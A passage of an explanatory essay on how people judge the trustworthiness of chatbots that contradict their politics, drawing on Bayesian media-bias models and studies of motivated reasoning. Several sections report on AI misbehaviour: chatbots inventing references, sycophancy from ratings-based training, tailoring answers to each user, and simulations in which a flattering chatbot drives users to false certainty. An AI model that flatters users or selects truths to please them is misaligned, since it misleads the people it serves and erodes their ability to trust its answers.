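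Drew had made the same kind of mistake in every group, so the difference in trust didn't reflect its record. In ordinary use, a willingness to correct errors is a good sign as long as the corrections are right. But a chatbot can also withdraw a correct answer because the user objected, and to the user the two look alike. If the accountant's chatbot had changed its answer when he asked again, he might have thought it more honest, even though it would have replaced a true answer with a false one.

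### Citations and success on other tasks

The Edinburgh students trusted ChatGPT least for finding references, at 2.19 out of 5, compared with 3.05 for summarising and 3.01 for coding. Yet students who trusted its references more also tended to trust ChatGPT more overall, and this correlation (0.31) was the strongest for any task. Bouyzourn and Birch suggest that students were mistaking confident output for accuracy.

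Another possible explanation is that references are one of the few things students had checked. Ishaan, a postgraduate, at first trusted ChatGPT to gather information, but stopped when he looked up its references and found that some didn't exist. For someone like him, the references were a sensible test of the whole system. A survey taken at a single point in time can't separate these explanations. A citation that nobody opens is weak evidence of accuracy, because an invented one can look real and even a real source may not support the claim.

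The accountant relied more on the chatbot's success with his tax questions. People generalise about each other in the same way. MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people*, a report on research by Keyon Vafa, Sendhil Mullainathan and their co-author Rambachan, gives the example of someone who sees a friend correct other people's grammar and expects the friend to write good sentences too. The researchers argue that people form beliefs about language models like this as well. These beliefs can be wrong because a model that is good at one task may fail at another that a equally skilled person could do. It may explain a difficult point of tax law well and still give last year's registration deadline, although a person who could explain the law would be expected to know what year it is.

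The Edinburgh students don't seem to have based their overall trust in ChatGPT on every task they used it for. Their trust in it for code was almost unrelated to their overall trust (a correlation of 0.09). Tom, a computer science student, trusted it for debugging because "either it gets it right or I still have the bug". That reason applies only where mistakes are obvious, so it gave him no grounds for trusting ChatGPT elsewhere. Duggan made a similar distinction between his marketing emails and politics.

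None of these studies tested whether a good record on other tasks makes people believe a model's political answers. The Edinburgh results suggest that such a record might help most when the other task resembles a political question, since trust in a model for gathering information and solving problems correlated, though weakly, with overall trust. Tax law is closer to tariffs than coding is, so the accountant had more reason than Tom to extend his trust to the model's answers on tariffs.

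### When political disagreement lowers judged skill

Conversely, a source's politics can affect how skilled it seems at something else. Marks, Copland and colleagues tested this in *Epistemic spillovers* (2019) with a task unrelated to politics. American participants saw coloured shapes and guessed whether each was a "blap", a category the researchers had made up. Between shapes, they said whether they agreed with political statements, such as that a lower voting age would get young people interested in politics. After each response they saw another participant's supposed answer, and for the shapes they also learned who had been right.

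The four other "participants" were really algorithms. Two agreed with the person on 80% of the political statements and two on 20%. Within each pair, one judged 80% of the shapes correctly and the other 50%, which is no better than chance. The person then rated, from 0 to 100, how good each source was at judging shapes.

| Source | Rating, first experiment | Rating, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
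| Like-minded, 80% right | 75 | 72 |
| Like-minded, 50% right | 69 | 67 |
| Opposed, 80% right | 63 | 62 |
| Opposed, 50% right | 56 | 58 |

In both experiments, people thought a politically like-minded source who was guessing was better at the shape task than a political opponent who was right four times out of five. Political agreement raised the ratings by about 9 to 13 points, more than real skill did.

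The ratings affected what people did next. Participants judged new shapes and could choose which of two sources to consult, believing that accuracy would earn them a bonus. In the first experiment, they picked the like-minded guesser 30% of the time and the skilled opponent 24% of the time. The gap was similar in the second experiment, 27% to 23%, but could have been due to chance. The evidence that people misjudge opponents' skill is therefore stronger than the evidence that they prefer a like-minded guesser to a skilled opponent.

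Only participants who could reliably say which sources were similar to them went on to this stage, 97 of 154 in the first experiment and 101 of 186 in the second. Political agreement may matter less to people who don't notice it as readily. The participants also believed the sources were people, and they might not hold a chatbot's politics against it as much.

In the first experiment, a source's skill at shapes had little effect on how similar people felt to that source. They felt slightly more similar to the like-minded source who was good at shapes than to the one who was guessing (81 against 77). Skill made no significant difference between the two political opponents. This result doesn't show whether people believe what a skilled opponent says about politics.

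Going by these results, the accountant's disagreement with the chatbot about tariffs should also have lowered his opinion of its tax advice. Instead, he still thinks it is intelligent and doubts only its honesty. One reason may be that he had more evidence of its skill. Marks and colleagues' participants saw each source judge 20 shapes. A skilled source got about 16 right and a guesser about 10, a difference that is easy to lose track of among four sources. The accountant had a year of tax returns that the tax office had checked.

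## Can it be reasonable to trust a capable model less because it contradicts you?

The accountant still thinks the chatbot is intelligent because of his year of tax returns. Whether he had good reason to trust it less about politics is a separate question, and economists have studied a similar one about newspapers. People who read foreign news usually can't check it either, so they judge a newspaper partly by whether its reports sound likely.

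*Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2005; published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2006) gives the example of a newspaper reporting that scientists have achieved cold fusion. A reader who thinks this very unlikely will conclude that the newspaper probably has poor information or has misjudged the evidence, even if she has no attachment to the belief it contradicts. Inaccurate sources contradict the truth more often than accurate ones do, so if she is fairly sure what the truth is, a source that contradicts her is more likely to be inaccurate. The argument assumes a Bayesian reader, who revises her probabilities exactly as the evidence requires.

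### Ann and Ben

Suppose Ann and Ben both ask a chatbot whether foreign exporters paid most of the cost of the recent tariffs. Before asking, Ann thinks there is a 0.8 probability that they did, and Ben thinks there is a 0.2 probability. Each also thinks there is a 0.5 chance that the chatbot is always right on such questions and a 0.5 chance that it is right only 60% of the time. The chatbot says that exporters did not pay most of the cost.

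To update, Ann multiplies the prior of each possibility by the probability that it would have led to this answer, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. A perfect chatbot answers "false" only if the claim is false, to which she gave a probability of 0.2. A noisy chatbot answers "false" if the claim is false and it gets the question right (0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12), or if the claim is true and it gets the question wrong (0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32). The total is 0.44, so by her estimates a noisy chatbot was more than twice as likely as a perfect one to give this answer. Her probability that the chatbot is perfect falls from 0.5 to (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.44), or 0.31.

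Ben expected a perfect chatbot to say "false" with probability 0.8 and a noisy one to say it with probability 0.56, so his probability that the chatbot is perfect rises to 0.59. He and Ann heard the same answer and applied the same rule, but he now trusts the chatbot nearly twice as much as she does.

The general formula is short. If *q* is the probability that someone gave to the reported answer, and *p* is the accuracy of a noisy source, then a perfect source was more likely than a noisy one to give that answer by a factor of

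*q* / (*qp* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*)).

This is greater than one whenever *q* is greater than one half. Any answer a person thought more likely than not therefore improves their opinion of the source, however good the noisy alternative is. Gentzkow and Shapiro keep the reader's prior below *p* in the rest of their analysis, because otherwise a noisy source's news would be useless to her. Ann's prior of 0.8 breaks that limit, but the updating step doesn't depend on it.

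The chatbot's answer also changes what Ann believes about tariffs. If exporters did pay, only a noisy chatbot could have said otherwise, so her confidence that they did falls from 0.8 to 0.5. Ben's falls from 0.2 to 0.06. Ann therefore trusts the chatbot less but still learns a good deal from it. Someone who trusts a source less for contradicting him but remains exactly as confident in his own view isn't reasoning as she does.

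Ann could easily make a mistake here that seems sensible to her. She might lower the chatbot's chance of being perfect to 0.31 because of its answer, and then use that lower figure to decide how seriously to take the same answer. She would then give the claim a probability of 0.60 instead of 0.50, because she would have counted her surprise twice.

Opinions of American news outlets fit the argument. In a 2002 Pew survey that Gentzkow and Shapiro cite, nearly 30% of conservatives said they could believe all or most of what Fox News reported, compared with less than 15% of liberals. For National Public Radio, the figures were under 20% of conservatives and over 35% of liberals. But motivated reasoning would produce the same pattern. In a 1979 experiment, the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper found that people rated studies of the death penalty as better done when the results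 supported their own view. Gentzkow and Shapiro point out that this finding is equally consistent with Bayes' rule and with a desire to have one's beliefs confirmed, though many researchers treat it as evidence of the latter. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers need experiments that vary people's motives separately from their priors.

### From error to slant

So far, Ann has considered only whether the chatbot is good or bad at answering questions. The accountant suspected that it had an aim other than telling the truth. *Spin Cycle*, Chicago Booth's account of the research for general readers, also mentions that a source that reports something unlikely may have had such an aim. Gentzkow and Shapiro's economic model doesn't include a source with political aims of its own, so the next step extends the model, using numbers chosen for illustration.

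Suppose the chatbot could be accurate, noisy (again right 60% of the time) or slanted. A slanted chatbot answers "false" here whatever the truth is, because that answer suits the Democrats. On nonpolitical matters, such as tax returns, a slanted chatbot is as good as an accurate one. The table shows what Ann and Ben conclude from the answer about tariffs, first if they know nothing about the chatbot and then if it has already done well on other tasks.

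| | Accurate | Noisy | Slanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No record, before the answer | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Ann, after the answer | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| Ben, after the answer | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| Good record, before the answer | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Ann, after the answer | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.77 |
| Ben, after the answer | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.52 |

The good record in the lower half of the table can be short. A noisy chatbot would get three tax questions in a row right about 22% of the time, while the other two would always do so. Three correct answers are therefore enough to move the starting probabilities from a third each to roughly 0.10 for the noisy chatbot and 0.45 for each of the others.

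Ann is slightly more inclined to think the chatbot accurate with the record (0.15) than without it (0.12), so the record doesn't cause her distrust. She thought a slanted chatbot was five times as likely as an accurate one to say "false", so in both cases she ends up thinking slant five times as likely as accuracy. With the record, noise becomes a much less plausible explanation for the answer, and most of the probability it loses goes to slant. After a year of correct tax answers, the probability of noise would be close to zero, leaving about 0.17 for accuracy and 0.83 for slant. This reasoning therefore leads someone who is confident about tariffs and has seen the chatbot do well elsewhere to rate it as the accountant does, high on competence and low on truthfulness.

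Ben's suspicion also rises a little, from 0.45 to 0.52, even though he got the answer he expected, because a slanted chatbot was certain to give that answer and an accurate one was only likely to. This may be part of why Democrats in Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's study also saw a slant to the left.

Suspecting slant also means Ann changes her opinion about tariffs less, since an answer from a chatbot that always says "false" gives her no evidence. Her belief that exporters paid falls only to 0.67 or 0.68, compared with 0.5 when she considered only perfect and noisy chatbots. To keep her belief at 0.8, she would have to be certain that the chatbot was slanted.

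The strength of the accountant's defence depends largely on how much he suspected slant beforehand and whether he had good grounds for it. In the second half of the table, Ann gave slant a probability of 0.45 before hearing anything about tariffs. If she had given it 0.05, with 0.85 for accuracy and 0.10 for noise, the same answer would have left her at 0.64 for accuracy and 0.19 for slant. The accountant has some grounds for suspicion, because raters and journalists have found that several companies' chatbots lean left. Those findings are a reason to think slant is possible, but they are weak evidence that a chatbot would give the wrong answer to a factual question about who paid a tax.

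The table also assumes that competence is general. If a chatbot can be excellent on tax law but noisy on the economics of trade, Ann should keep most of the 0.27 she first gave to noise, however many tax questions it got right. Vafa and his co-authors describe the mistake of expecting a chatbot's skills to go together as a person's do. Someone who makes this mistake will be too quick to rule out error and blame slant.

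Asking again could mislead the accountant in a similar way, because a chatbot draws both answers from the same training and may well repeat a mistake. Its second answer is therefore much weaker evidence than a second opinion. If a noisy chatbot's mistakes were independent, it would be less likely to repeat a wrong answer, and hearing "false" twice would raise Ann's probability of slant from 0.61 to 0.71.

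Even a 0.83 probability that the chatbot is slanted would not justify the accountant's conclusion that it is dishonest, because a slanted chatbot can still be honest.

### The incentive to say what people expect

If people think better of a source when it tells them what they expect, a source that wants a good reputation has a reason to tell them what they expect. Gentzkow and Shapiro model this incentive with a news outlet that is either perfectly informed and honest, or "normal", meaning that its information is imperfect and it can choose what to report. In the model, readers care only about the truth, and the outlet cares only about seeming accurate.

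Suppose readers think there is a 60% chance that exporters paid, and a normal outlet's information is right 70% of the time. Readers expect a perfect outlet to report that exporters paid in 60% of cases. A normal outlet that reported honestly would do so in only 54% (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3), because its mistakes pull its reports towards an even split. Unexpected reports would then count against it. If readers never learn the truth, the normal outlet does best by misreporting some of its unexpected findings to match the perfect outlet's 60%. Its findings are unexpected in 46% of cases, and it has to reduce its unexpected reports to 40%, so it misreports about 13% of those findings. If readers start at 65%, it misreports about 20%.

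In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, nobody wants slanted news. They show that when perfect outlets are rare, forcing normal outlets to be honest would leave readers no worse off and the outlets better off. But if readers expected an outlet to report honestly, it would be tempted to slant its reports.

The story also shows a limit to Ann's reasoning. Once readers know that outlets slant their reports in this way, they can no longer judge an outlet's quality by whether its report matches what they expected. If they have no prospect of learning the truth, they end up with the same opinion of the outlet whatever it reports. Ann's loss of trust makes sense if the chatbot simply gives its best answer, but much less sense if she believes it is trying to please her.

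Training on people's ratings can have an effect similar to an editor's choice of headlines, even though AI companies don't choose each answer. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) attributes sycophancy to this training. Companies also have a commercial incentive, since participants in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) rated their likelihood of using a sycophantic chatbot again 13% higher. If Gentzkow and Shapiro's argument carries over, companies could end up with sycophantic chatbots even if every rater sincerely tried to reward accuracy. Raters who couldn't check answers about tariffs would reasonably prefer the one that seemed more likely to be true, and training would push the chatbot towards what they already believed.

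A mixed audience can counteract this. In the economic model, an outlet with equal numbers of readers on each side reports honestly, because any report that raises its reputation with one half lowers it with the other. Outlets can also divide the market, with each slanting its news towards its own readers. Republicans and Democrats use chatbots at similar rates, so a chatbot that gave everyone the same answer would have a mixed audience. But a chatbot answers Ann and Ben separately and may remember what each has said before, so it could lean one way for Ann and the other way for Ben without either seeing the other's answer. This weakens the safeguard, but current chatbots don't seem to tailor their answers this much, since the shift that the Princeton researchers measured in ChatGPT was small.

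### When agreement may be flattery

A contradiction lowers trust less when the chatbot might be a flatterer. Suppose that Ann thinks her chatbot is equally likely to be accurate, noisy or a flatterer that always tells her what she believes. If it agrees with her that exporters paid, her probability that it is accurate rises only from 0.33 to 0.34, since a flatterer would have said the same. If it says that they didn't pay, the probability falls only to 0.31, because the contradiction counts against its accuracy but also rules out flattery. When she considered only accurate and noisy chatbots, a contradiction lowered the probability from 0.5 to 0.31.

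The accountant's chatbot gave the same unwelcome answer after he questioned it. He took this as a sign of dishonesty, but it was also evidence against sycophancy, a common form of unreliability, because a sycophantic chatbot would have been more likely to change its answer.

Knowing that flattery is possible may not be enough to recognize it. Chandra and colleagues simulated 100-round conversations between a chatbot and an ideal Bayesian user. In each round, the user states an opinion and the chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence. It then either reports one of them at random or, with a fixed probability, makes whichever claim will most strengthen the user's opinion, true or not. Users who assumed that the chatbot was impartial became 99% sure of something false in almost none of the conversations if it never flattered them, and in half of them if it always did.

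The researchers also simulated users who knew the chatbot might flatter them and estimated how much it was doing so as the conversation went on. These users still went wrong, but less often. Restricting the chatbot to true statements helped but didn't solve the problem, because it could still choose the truths that suited the user. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes the underlying error as circular. The chatbot picks an example because it fits the user's hypothesis, and the user then counts the example as independent support.

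These simulations of perfect reasoners show that careful reasoning does not fully protect people from being misled, and that a long run of agreement can be very weak evidence of reliability. They don't measure how often real users are misled.

### Judging by your own yardstick

Ann also assumes that her probabilities are well calibrated. If they are, her method works well in the long run. Over many claims she considers 80% likely, a perfect chatbot would contradict her 20% of the time and a noisy one 44% of the time, so she could tell them apart by counting contradictions. But suppose that only half of those confident beliefs are true. A perfect chatbot would then contradict her half the time, and she would wrongly conclude that it was noisy, becoming more certain with each new batch of answers.

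Half is a large error, but Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang (2023) show in *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources* that a small one can be enough. They consider someone who follows many issues, from the effectiveness of masks to election fraud, and never learns the truth about any of them. On each issue she compares a source's report with her own reasoning, which draws on logic and personal experience. She knows her reasoning is unreliable but believes it is free of political bias, so she decides a source is accurate if its reports tend to match her conclusions across many issues.

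The economists measure accuracy and bias as correlations, which are zero when two things are unrelated and one when they move together perfectly. A source's accuracy, *A*, is the correlation between its reports and the truth. Its bias, *B*, is the correlation between its reports and the conservative position, so a negative *B* means a liberal bias. The same two quantities for the reader's own reasoning are *a* and *b*. The economists concentrate on the case where the truth favours neither side on average.

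The reader's conclusions can match a source's reports because both follow the truth, which contributes *aA* to the correlation between them, or because both lean the same way, which contributes *bB*. So the correlation she observes is *aA* + *bB*. Since she believes that her own bias is zero, she puts all of it down to the truth. She then divides by *a* to work out how accurate the source must be:

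trust = (*aA* + *bB*) / *a* = *A* + *bB*/*a*.

The second term, *bB*/*a*, is her mistake. It divides her bias by the accuracy of her own reasoning, so even a small bias matters if that accuracy is low.

Suppose a right-leaning reader and a left-leaning reader both reason with an accuracy of 0.2, but the first has a bias of 0.1 and the second a bias of −0.1. The table shows how much each would come to trust three sources.

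| Source | Accuracy | Bias | Right-leaning reader's trust | Left-leaning reader's trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Slanted right | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Slanted left | 0.4 | −0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

Both readers trust a slanted source that shares their politics more than a much more accurate neutral source, even though their biases account for only about 1% of the variation in their own conclusions. The right-leaning reader's conclusions have a correlation of 0.12 with the neutral source and 0.14 with the right-slanted one. This small gap looks important to her because her reasoning is so weak that she would expect a correlation of only 0.2 even with a perfect source. If her reasoning had an accuracy of 0.8 and the same bias, she would estimate the right-slanted source's accuracy at 0.475 and correctly prefer the neutral one.

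People are therefore most likely to misjudge sources on subjects that they can't work out for themselves. The accountant might reason well about who pays a payroll tax but badly about who pays a tariff, so a slight political lean would distort his judgement of the chatbot most when the subject is tariffs.

### How a neutral source can look slanted

Readers in this economic model can also see slant that isn't there. The right-leaning reader notices that her own conclusions tend to be conservative. Since she thinks they are unbiased, she infers that the truth tends to be conservative, so a neutral source seems to her to lean left. With the numbers in the table, she would put that source's bias at −0.35, and the left-leaning reader would put it at +0.35.

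In Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's study, Democrats and Republicans both mostly saw a slant to the left in chatbots, and Republicans saw more of it. If the chatbots had been neutral, the two groups would have seen slants in opposite directions. For the left-slanted source, whose true bias is −0.6, the same calculation gives −0.75 for the right-leaning reader and −0.29 for the left-leaning one. This is much closer to the ratings, which suggests that many of the chatbots did lean left. The comparison is loose because the raters compared anonymous answers and didn't follow a source over many issues.

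### Can people do without the yardstick?

The weakest assumption here is that people are completely sure their own reasoning is unbiased. Gentzkow and colleagues defend it with psychological research in which people underestimate their own biases, and they show that their results still hold if people admit to a small fixed bias. Someone who knew the size and direction of her bias could subtract it and avoid the problem, but it is hard to see how she could learn this if she never learned the truth about anything.

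She can't stop relying on her own judgement, either. The economists prove that without something she already trusts to compare a source against, she could never rule out that the source was always right, always wrong or completely uninformative. Her starting point might be what scientists say, what her mother says or the Bible. So it wasn't foolish of the accountant to compare the chatbot's answer with his own view. If he made a mistake, it was being too sure of that view.

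Following more sources doesn't reliably help. Following outlets from both sides can leave people's trust just as divided as before, and may increase their disagreement about facts. Competition can also make things worse, because a single outlet with equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning readers does best by being neutral, while competing outlets profit by serving each side separately. Gentzkow and Shapiro had reached the opposite conclusion about competition, largely because the rival outlets in their model learn the truth and report it, which exposes any outlet that has slanted the news. In the later paper, reports are never checked against the truth.

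### What happens when the truth comes out

Suppose that Ann and Ben later learn for certain that exporters did not pay most of the cost, so the chatbot was right. A perfect chatbot was certain to be right and a noisy one had a 0.6 chance, so both now give a probability of 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.3), or 0.63, that it is perfect. Their different priors no longer matter. Ann's trust has doubled from 0.31, while Ben's has risen only slightly from 0.59, which is why a surprising report that proves true can greatly improve a source's reputation. If the chatbot had been wrong, both would know that it wasn't perfect.

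The prospect of being found out also affects what sources say. Gentzkow and Shapiro show that a normal outlet slants its reports less as readers become more likely to learn the truth, and stops slanting them altogether once that chance is high enough. Weather forecasters learn the next day whether they were right, and when they give a 20% chance of rain, it rains about 20% of the time.

People also want accurate forecasts for practical reasons, so Gentzkow and Shapiro looked for a case with strong feelings and little at stake. They found that the New York Times' sports editors showed no overall favouritism towards New York's two football teams in their predictions from 1994 to 2000. Boston Globe writers did favour their local team somewhat more than the average team, so some bias may remain even when results come quickly.

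Checking a chatbot's answer does less to dispel a suspicion that it is slanted. In the earlier example, Ann initially thinks the chatbot is equally likely to be accurate, noisy or slanted. Learning that its answer was right raises her probability that it is accurate from 0.12 to 0.38, but her probability that it is slanted is then also 0.38. This is because a chatbot that always says what suits the Democrats will be right whenever the facts suit them. To tell an accurate chatbot from a slanted one, she needs to see it answer correctly when the truth suits the Republicans. One such answer would rule out the slanted chatbot in the example, but real slant is rarely so consistent, so a real user would need several.

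Political claims can seldom be tested this way. Gentzkow and Shapiro contrast weather and sport with foreign wars, tax policy and global warming, where outcomes are hard to observe and may not be known until long after the report. To find out who paid for the tariffs, the accountant would have to rely on economists' estimates. If he judges economists by whether they agree with him, he is applying the same standard to the new evidence that he applied to the chatbot's answer.

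A chatbot's reliability is harder to judge than a newspaper's. A newspaper's rivals can read a slanted story and object, but usually only the user sees what a chatbot told him. Companies also replace their chatbots so often that by the time a claim about tariffs is settled, the user may have a different version and have to decide whether the old version's record applies to the new one.

Some political claims are settled quickly and publicly, such as registration deadlines, vote counts and the monthly inflation figure. But a chatbot's slant is unlikely to make it get a deadline wrong, so correct deadlines are no better evidence of neutrality than correct tax answers. An inflation figure that makes the Democrats look bad would be a better test, provided the accountant asked for it and remembered the answer the next time the chatbot contradicted him.

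## How much of the distrust is motivated reasoning?

Suppose the accountant voted for the president who imposed the tariffs. If American importers paid for them, a policy he supported has cost some of his own clients money. He might call the chatbot dishonest because its answer is unwelcome, however likely it is to be right. This explanation is hard to tell apart from the Bayesian one because he both expected and wanted the opposite answer, and most people who support a party are in the same position. But good evidence about tariffs should restore a Bayesian's trust in the chatbot, whereas someone protecting a political loyalty may discount that evidence too.

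### Two studies that both explanations fit

Gentzkow and Shapiro thought the death-penalty experiment in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979) fitted both explanations. Lord, Ross and Lepper gave 48 undergraduates one study that seemed to show that the death penalty deters crime and another that seemed to show that it doesn't. Students preferred the study that agreed with them and reported that their beliefs had shifted further in that direction, so the same evidence seemed to push supporters and opponents further apart.

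In a simple case, a Bayesian who reads one study on each side of a question wouldn't change her beliefs about it. Suppose Ann is 80% sure that the death penalty deters crime and, as with the chatbot, thinks each study is equally likely to be perfect or right only 60% of the time. After reading both, she gives the study that agrees with her a 50% chance of being perfect and the other only 12.5%. But she remains 80% sure about deterrence, because one result on each side is equally likely whether or not the death penalty deters crime.

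The shift in beliefs would therefore be better evidence of motive than the ratings, but later researchers found it less dependable. In four follow-up studies, Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) again found that people strongly favoured essays that agreed with them. They also found polarisation on the death penalty, as measured by people's own reports of how much their attitudes had changed. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996) distinguishes moving from a moderate view to an extreme one, which is real polarisation, from forming a moderate view after having none, and concludes that real polarisation happens but is infrequent. The biased ratings are therefore the most dependable part of the 1979 result, but they don't distinguish the two explanations.

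The other classic study is about perceived slant. In *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (1985), Vallone, Ross and Lepper showed pro-Israeli and pro-Arab students the same American network news coverage of a 1982 massacre of Palestinians in Beirut. Each group thought that the coverage and the people responsible for it were biased against their side. Psychologists now call this the hostile media effect.

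Vallone and his colleagues offered two explanations. First, each group had its own view of the merits of the case, and so of what fair coverage would look like. If a student sincerely believes that nine-tenths of the relevant facts favour her side, a programme that splits its time equally will seem slanted to her. This doesn't require motivated reasoning, and it resembles how a neutral source looks slanted to both readers in Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang's economic model. Second, each group remembered more negative than positive references to its own side. Motivated reasoning seems a likelier cause of that, though people may also notice criticism of their own side more.

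The hostile media effect may partly explain why Republicans saw more slant in chatbots than Democrats did, but it can't explain why both groups mostly saw a left-leaning slant.

### A message with nothing to learn from

To isolate motive, an experiment needs a message that people want or don't want to hear but that gives them no reason to trust its source more or less. Thaler (2020) created such messages in *The Fake News Effect* by first asking Americans factual questions with numerical answers, such as the murder rate in 2016, at the end of Barack Obama's presidency. Participants gave a number they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. A computer then told them that the true answer was above or below their number. The message came either from "True News", which was always right, or from "Fake News", which was always wrong, and participants estimated the probability that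 it came from True News.

Suppose that Ann supports the Republicans and guesses 60 murders per million people. She then reads that the answer is greater than 60. True News would send this message if the rate is above 60, and she has just said that the chance of that is one half. Fake News would send it if the rate is below 60, and she thinks that the chance of that is also one half. The message therefore tells her nothing about which source sent it, whatever she believes about crime, because her belief is already in the guess. But as a Republican she may like the idea that crime was high under Obama, and if so, she may be inclined to trust the message. (The real figure was 53, so the message was from Fake News.)

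Thaler ran the experiment in 2018 with nine political topics, including climate change, gun laws and racial discrimination. He analysed 897 people who preferred one of the two parties, about 70% of them Democrats. On average, they rated a message that suited their party as 9 percentage points more likely to be true than one that didn't. The gap was statistically significant on eight of the nine topics. It was about 4 points for people who rated the parties almost equally and, according to the fitted trend, about 14 points for someone who gave one party the highest possible rating and the other the lowest.

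More accurate estimates gave participants a better chance of a $10 bonus, yet they averaged about 66 points out of 100, when answering "fifty-fifty" every time would have scored 75. They also trusted Fake News 6 points more than True News on political topics. Fake News messages always misstated the direction of a participant's error, so someone who had guessed too high read that the answer was higher still. Thaler argues that people's errors on political questions tend to lie in the direction they would like to be true, so these false messages were often welcome. Participants did not trust Fake News more on neutral questions, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States.

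Some participants may have given answers that favored their party without believing them. Thaler checked this by letting half of them revise their guesses. Anyone who was only favoring their party would already have skewed their first guess and had no reason to move it further. But participants followed welcome messages more often than unwelcome ones, and the difference disappeared once Thaler controlled for how much they trusted each message. Their stated trust therefore seems to have been sincere.

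Another possibility is that people guessed hastily, then thought of more reasons favouring their own side when they saw the question again. In that case, their first number would not have been a true midpoint. Thaler found that participants spent about the same time on welcome and unwelcome messages, which is weak evidence against this explanation.

When Thaler repeated the experiment a year later with new participants, the gap shrank to 7.1 points on questions with the original wording and 3.5 points on new or reworded ones. Three of the original topics, including crime under Obama, no longer showed a significant effect. Motive seems to affect trust, but more on some questions than others.

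### How large is the effect of motive?

Thaler's economic model allows a rough comparison of motive with inference. It treats a motive as if it were an extra piece of evidence:

odds after the message = odds before × evidence × motive.

The odds that a source is truthful are the probability that it is truthful divided by the probability that it isn't. A message multiplies these odds by an evidence term and a motive term. The evidence term is how many times as likely a truthful source was to send the message as an untruthful one. The motive term is the effect of wanting the message to be true or false, and for a Bayesian it is always 1. Thaler's design sets the evidence term to 1, so any partisan gap has to come from motive. Compared with messages on neutral topics, an unwelcome message multiplied the odds by about 0.77 and a welcome one by about 1.19.

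In the earlier tariff example, the evidence term was 0.45, which lowered Ann's probability that the chatbot was perfect from 0.5 to 0.31. If the answer was also unwelcome, and motive affected her as much as it affected Thaler's average participant, her probability would fall further, to 0.26. Inference would account for 19 percentage points and motive for 5. Ann's numbers are invented and a chatbot is not a message labelled True or Fake News, so the split is only illustrative. But it shows that a real effect of motive can be much smaller than the effect of a strong prior.

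It also probably understates the role of motive, because Ann's prior may itself come partly from motivated reasoning. If she has spent years trusting welcome news a little too much, some of her 80% confidence about tariffs comes from that habit. In Thaler's data, the amount by which people favoured Republican messages over Democratic ones explained 13% of the variation in how Republican their factual beliefs were, compared with 7% for age, gender, race, education, income, religion and the politics of their state combined. These are correlations, so they don't establish how the beliefs arose. Still, a person can respond to a chatbot exactly as Bayes' rule requires while relying on a prior that wishful thinking helped to form.

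### Wanting accuracy and wanting agreement

Motive may also affect what people choose to read, even when it doesn't change how accurate they think it is. *The Demand for News* (Chopra, Haaland and Roth, 2024) separated the two by changing what Americans knew about how a newspaper reports.

The nonpartisan Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the effects of bills for Congress, had said that a $15 minimum wage would lift 900,000 people out of poverty and eliminate 1.4 million jobs. The Boston Herald had published one article that gave only the jobs figure and another that gave both. The researchers described both findings to all participants, told half of them about the first article and half about the second, and then offered everyone a free weekly newsletter of the Herald's articles on economic policy. A second experiment did the same with a Republican health care bill. This time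 the one-sided article favoured the Democrats, reporting that over 20 million more people would be uninsured but leaving out a saving of more than $100 billion.

Learning about a one-sided article should always put off readers who care only about accuracy, but it should attract readers who care only about having their views confirmed if the omission suits their side. The table compares people who learned about the one-sided article with those who learned about the balanced one.

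| Voters | One-sided article favoured | Perceived accuracy (standard deviations) | Newsletter sign-ups (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden | Republicans | −0.90 | −8.6 |
| Biden | Democrats | −0.72 | −2.6 |
| Trump | Republicans | −0.17 | +0.5 |
| Trump | Democrats | −0.54 | −5.2 |

Between 16% and 19% of people who learned about the balanced articles signed up, so a fall of 8.6 percentage points cuts sign-ups by nearly half. The two small changes in sign-ups could be due to chance.

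The clearest evidence is from the Biden voters. They thought the newsletter much less accurate whichever side the omission favoured, but were significantly less put off when it favoured their own. Using all the results, Chopra and colleagues estimated that accuracy had a weight of 0.41 in people's decisions and confirmation 0.59, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out equal weights. *Do people demand fact-checked news?* (2022) reports a similar result from an earlier experiment by the same researchers. Democrats thought fact-checking made a newsletter from a like-minded source more accurate, but they showed little extra demand for it.

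Biden voters, at least, were less partisan in judging accuracy than in choosing news. Trump voters largely overlooked an omission that suited them. That might be motivated reasoning, but it might also be inference, since someone who doubts that a higher minimum wage reduces poverty won't think the article left out much that was true. Chopra and colleagues say the partisan differences in perceived accuracy are consistent with Gentzkow and Shapiro's theory. A preference for agreeable news is therefore poor evidence that people are deceiving themselves about which news is accurate.

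### Telling people that a chatbot is biased

In the discussion so far, users have judged a source mainly by what it reports, but they also hear from politicians and executives that chatbots are biased. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) gives several examples. Donald Trump has often called AI "woke" and has issued an executive order against "woke AI" in the federal government. Elon Musk, who sells a rival chatbot, blames "woke" training data for a left-wing bias. Democratic congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez warned in 2019 that human bias gets automated unless people address it. Some left-wing organisers have urged people to give up ChatGPT because of donations by AI companies and their executives.

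DiGiuseppe and Robison tested how a claim of this kind affects a conversation. In December 2025 and January 2026, they recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves, that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing, or that trade deficits destroy jobs. Each participant discussed one such belief with ChatGPT (GPT-4.1) over three rounds of messages. The researchers instructed the model to argue for the economists' view as persuasively as it could without making up evidence.

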